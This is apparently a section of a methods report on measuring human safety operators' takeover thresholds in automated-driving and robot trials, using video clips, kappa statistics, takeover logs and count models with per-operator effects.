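Rotating operators cancels the effect of their different takeover thresholds but doesn't measure those thresholds. Measuring them directly shows which operators are cautious, whether the crew's thresholds are drifting, and how the crew compares with one elsewhere. The easiest way to measure them is to show all operators the same recorded clips and ask when they would take over.

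*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* used this approach with recorded robot runs. The researchers set a reference time for each run, 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at the failure point they had built in, and scored each person's intervention by how many seconds it came before or after that time. A car company could set the reference time at the moment when the time to collision first drops below 3 seconds.

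Operators can also watch clips and answer yes or no to whether they would take over. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), videos averaging 26 seconds paused before the automated car's decision, and participants answered this question before seeing what the car did. Showing the outcome after each answer suited a study of trust, but a calibration test should hide outcomes until the end, because operators who repeatedly see the car succeed will probably become more tolerant in later clips.

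The clips should show ambiguous situations, since everyone gives the same answer to obvious ones. Sixty clips take about half an hour. If an operator would take over in 30% of them, the standard error of the log of that share is about 0.2, small enough to distinguish operators whose log shares differ by 0.5 or more.

Analysts often summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

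*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can't show whether two operators have different thresholds, as these two pairs illustrate after watching 100 clips each:

| | Operators A and B | Operators C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Both would take over | 18 | 18 |
| Only the first would | 22 | 12 |
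| Only the second would | 2 | 12 |
| Neither would | 58 | 58 |
| Observed agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The kappas are nearly equal, but A would take over twice as often as B because their thresholds differ. C and D would take over equally often, but in partly different situations, because they differ in what they find dangerous. The team should therefore publish each operator's takeover share as well as kappa.

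Few agreement studies of safety operators have been published, but researchers have tested large numbers of ordinary people. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) collected 141,628 risk ratings of driving clips from 2,164 online participants. The researchers removed sequences of ratings that were inconsistent with the group. That is reasonable when studying typical perception, but a test of operators is supposed to find people whose ratings differ from the group's, and this filter could remove them.

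Clips are easy to use, but the raters must work alone. *TriDrive* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting and driver monitoring, planned to use two independent raters who would not know which system they were judging. It instead used a five-member committee that discussed its judgments, so nobody can estimate how well individual raters would have agreed.

A staged hazard is closer to the real task. On a closed track, a foam pedestrian moves towards the car's path in the same way for every operator, and the team records how much time is left before a collision when each operator acts. Track time is expensive, and the hazard truly surprises each operator only once.

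### 5. Log the state at every takeover

A clip test measures an operator's takeover threshold on one day. To follow that threshold through a trial, the team needs to know how dangerous the situation was at each takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows that instrumented cars can record video and vehicle signals around each takeover. Its data set contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers using driver assistance on real roads, each with 10 seconds of recording before and after the system disengaged.

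The researchers screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 m/s (about 7 mph) for signs of danger. Some measurements were available for all of them, others for only about two-thirds:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | Takeovers with a valid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | From the car's motion sensors | 5,781 (100%) |
| Steering-wheel rate | From the steering sensor | 5,781 (100%) |
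| Distance from lane centre | From the camera's lane lines | 4,014 (69%) |
| Time to line crossing | Distance to the line ÷ sideways speed towards it | 3,820 (66%) |
| Time to collision | Gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed | 3,662 (63%) |

Time to collision has no value when the car isn't closing on anything, so some missing values are unavoidable. It also doesn't show how hard the car has to brake. A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 25 metres ahead has 2.5 seconds, and so does a car closing at 20 m/s from 50 metres. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the braking needed is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The slower-closing car needs 2 m/s² and the faster one needs 4 m/s². The log should therefore include speed, closing speed and gap, so that analysts can calculate either time to collision or the braking needed.

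Takeovers are easier to compare across vehicles if the log starts at the driver's first input rather than when the system disengages. Wang and Zhou found that the driver began to act before the system disengaged in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, but it depends partly on how each car's software responds to the pedals.

The lowest time to collision during the whole event is a poor measure of the driver's threshold for taking over, because it also depends on how hard the driver braked and what the other vehicle did. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

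Recording only takeovers still leaves out the doubtful moments when the operator did nothing. To include them, Wang and Zhou also sampled approaches during which the assistance stayed on. They followed 1,887 approaches for up to three seconds, and 308 ended in a disengagement. They then divided the car's closing speed by the remaining gap and compared the result with that of a model fitted to human driving. For each 0.01 per second by which the car exceeded the model, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher.

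A company could estimate each operator's takeover threshold from ordinary driving by adding a term for each operator to a model like this. It would have to store every close approach, whether or not the operator took over. Wang and Zhou used a sample of approaches, so they can't estimate the absolute probability of a takeover, and their drivers weren't trained safety operators.

A test car already has most of the necessary sensors, so the main costs are storing and reviewing the data. If the time left at takeover has a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds in similar situations, an analyst also needs about 140 takeovers in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a half-second drift.

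Logs often fail because nobody has sorted the takeovers by context. About 60% of the takeovers Wang and Zhou studied were for turns, lane changes or stops at lights and signs, where time to collision is a poor measure of a driver's tolerance of danger. Sorting takeovers is also difficult. When reviewers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels matched 79.4% of the time (kappa 0.53).

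### 6. Fit a count model

The final step combines the data in one equation. Each row of data covers one operator, version, site and hour of the shift, added up over days. The model is

*log(expected interventions) = log(miles) + a + bV + cS + gH + u*

- **log(miles)** accounts for exposure, so twice the miles give twice the expected interventions. Robot teams can use attempts.
- ***a*** is the log rate for a typical operator with the old version at the first site, at the start of a shift.
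- ***bV*** is the effect of the version. *V* is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and *e^b* estimates the machine ratio from the previous section.
- ***cS*** is the effect of the site, with *S* equal to 0 or 1.
- ***gH*** is the effect of *H*, the hours since the shift began. The team can use time since the last break instead, or include both.
- ***u*** is the operator's own tendency, which stays the same in every row for that person. Statisticians call it a random effect, because the model treats the operators as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much that group varies.

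Suppose a typical operator starting a shift at the first site intervenes 10 times per 1,000 miles with the old version, or twice in 200 miles. The new version has *b* = −0.4, a reduction of about a third, and *g* is −0.05 per hour. Three hours into a shift at that site, a typical operator would intervene 2 × *e*^(−0.4 − 0.15) = 1.15 times in 200 miles with the new version. A cautious operator with *u* = 0.5 would intervene 1.9 times, almost as often as the typical operator starting a shift with the old version. If the model left out *u*, the operator's caution would hide most of the improvement.

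The simplest version assumes that interventions are independent and follow a Poisson distribution. Real interventions cluster; for example, one set of roadworks may cause five in a morning. A negative binomial distribution allows for this and gives wider, more realistic error bars. If operators react differently to the new version, the analyst can replace *b* with *b + w*, as in the rotation example.

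Researchers have published similar models of California's disengagements, but few if any include a term for each safety operator. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) covers four manufacturers and uses a random multiplier, called a frailty, to capture differences between test vehicles. If each car usually has the same operator, that multiplier will combine the car's effect on the disengagement rate with the operator's. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) analyses monthly totals for each manufacturer, which hide differences between vehicles as well as between operators.

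*Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (2023) models whether ordinary drivers hand control to the car, letting preferences vary from person to person. A similar method would work for safety operators' takeovers.

An analyst can fit the model in a few days. The most common problem is having too few operators. Even with unlimited miles, a standard deviation of 0.5 estimated from eight operators is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.33 to 1.0. The model also can't correct a poor design, so if separate crews drove the two versions, even a correct model will give the standard error of 0.35.

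Simulating what would have happened without each takeover can complement the model by showing how many takeovers were necessary, though the simulation also relies on its own assumptions.

### A model of each decision to intervene

A count model explains how often people intervene but not what prompts them. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model every moment at which a person could take over from a robot. In simplified form,

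*P(intervene) = Φ(Q_h − Q_r − c)*

*Q_h* is how well the task should go after the person's own action, and *Q_r* is how well it should go after the action the person expects from the robot. Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the number in brackets. *c* is the effort of stepping in, and it works much like a takeover threshold. If *Q_h* exceeds *Q_r* by 1.0, someone with *c* = 0.5 intervenes with probability 69%, and someone with *c* = 1.5 with probability 31%.

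Nobody can observe these values directly. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula, which lets them replace a difference in value with a difference in the log probabilities of the actions. They then train two neural networks together, one for how the person would act and one for what the person expects of the robot. Half of the training score depends on predicting whether the person intervened at each moment, so moments without an intervention also count as evidence. The other half depends on predicting the correction.

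Ten people tested the model by supervising a robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. They first watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, and the researchers didn't tell them how often to intervene. People intervened around 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would be right about 60–70% of the time. The model predicted interventions better than that and than a plain neural network trained on earlier rounds.

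Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* by hand for each task, so a trial team can't use their results to rank operators. The team could estimate a separate *c* for each operator, but an operator who intervenes often might have a low *c* or might expect the robot to do badly. Showing every operator the same runs beforehand would reduce that ambiguity but not remove it.

The model also considers only the current situation, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see how a problem develops. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this matters, though they tested a simpler rule rather than MILE itself. The rule predicts an intervention whenever the robot's current action is poor. It identified 45% of interventions, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Their own model, based on stalled progress, did better on both measures. They didn't judge models by overall accuracy, because a model that never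 predicts an intervention will score well when interventions are rare.

### The limits of clips and staged hazards

An operator who watches clips at a desk can't be hurt and can't feel the car brake. Some people may wait longer than they would on the road, while others may press the button sooner because a false alarm has no consequences. Clips are therefore better for ranking operators than for predicting their intervention rates. The team can test the ranking by comparing each person's takeover share on the clips with the *u* that the count model estimates from real driving. With eight operators, the correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

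Operators on a test track expect a staged hazard, so they watch more closely and may act earlier than they would on the hundredth lap of a dull route. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of how ready drivers are to take over, states that its results may partly reflect adaptation to the experiment. Long, uneventful drives before the hazard help reduce this effect, and the team should analyse each operator's first encounter separately.

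### What to report

A reader who wants to check the comparison needs at least the following:

1. The exact takeover rule, the date on which the team froze it and any later departures from it.
2. Miles (or attempts) and interventions for every combination of operator, version and site, with a code for each operator. Readers can then refit the model themselves.
3. The rotation schedule, the order each operator actually followed, and how often operators guessed the version correctly.
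4. Each operator's takeover share on the clips, the kappa for each pair of operators, and the results of any staged hazards.
5. The spread of speeds and times to collision at the driver's first input, by version and month, with the share of missing readings.
6. The model equation, the estimated ratio between versions with its 95% range, and the standard deviation between operators.
7. The number of shifts and interventions the team excluded, with the reasons, and whether it chose those reasons before seeing the results.
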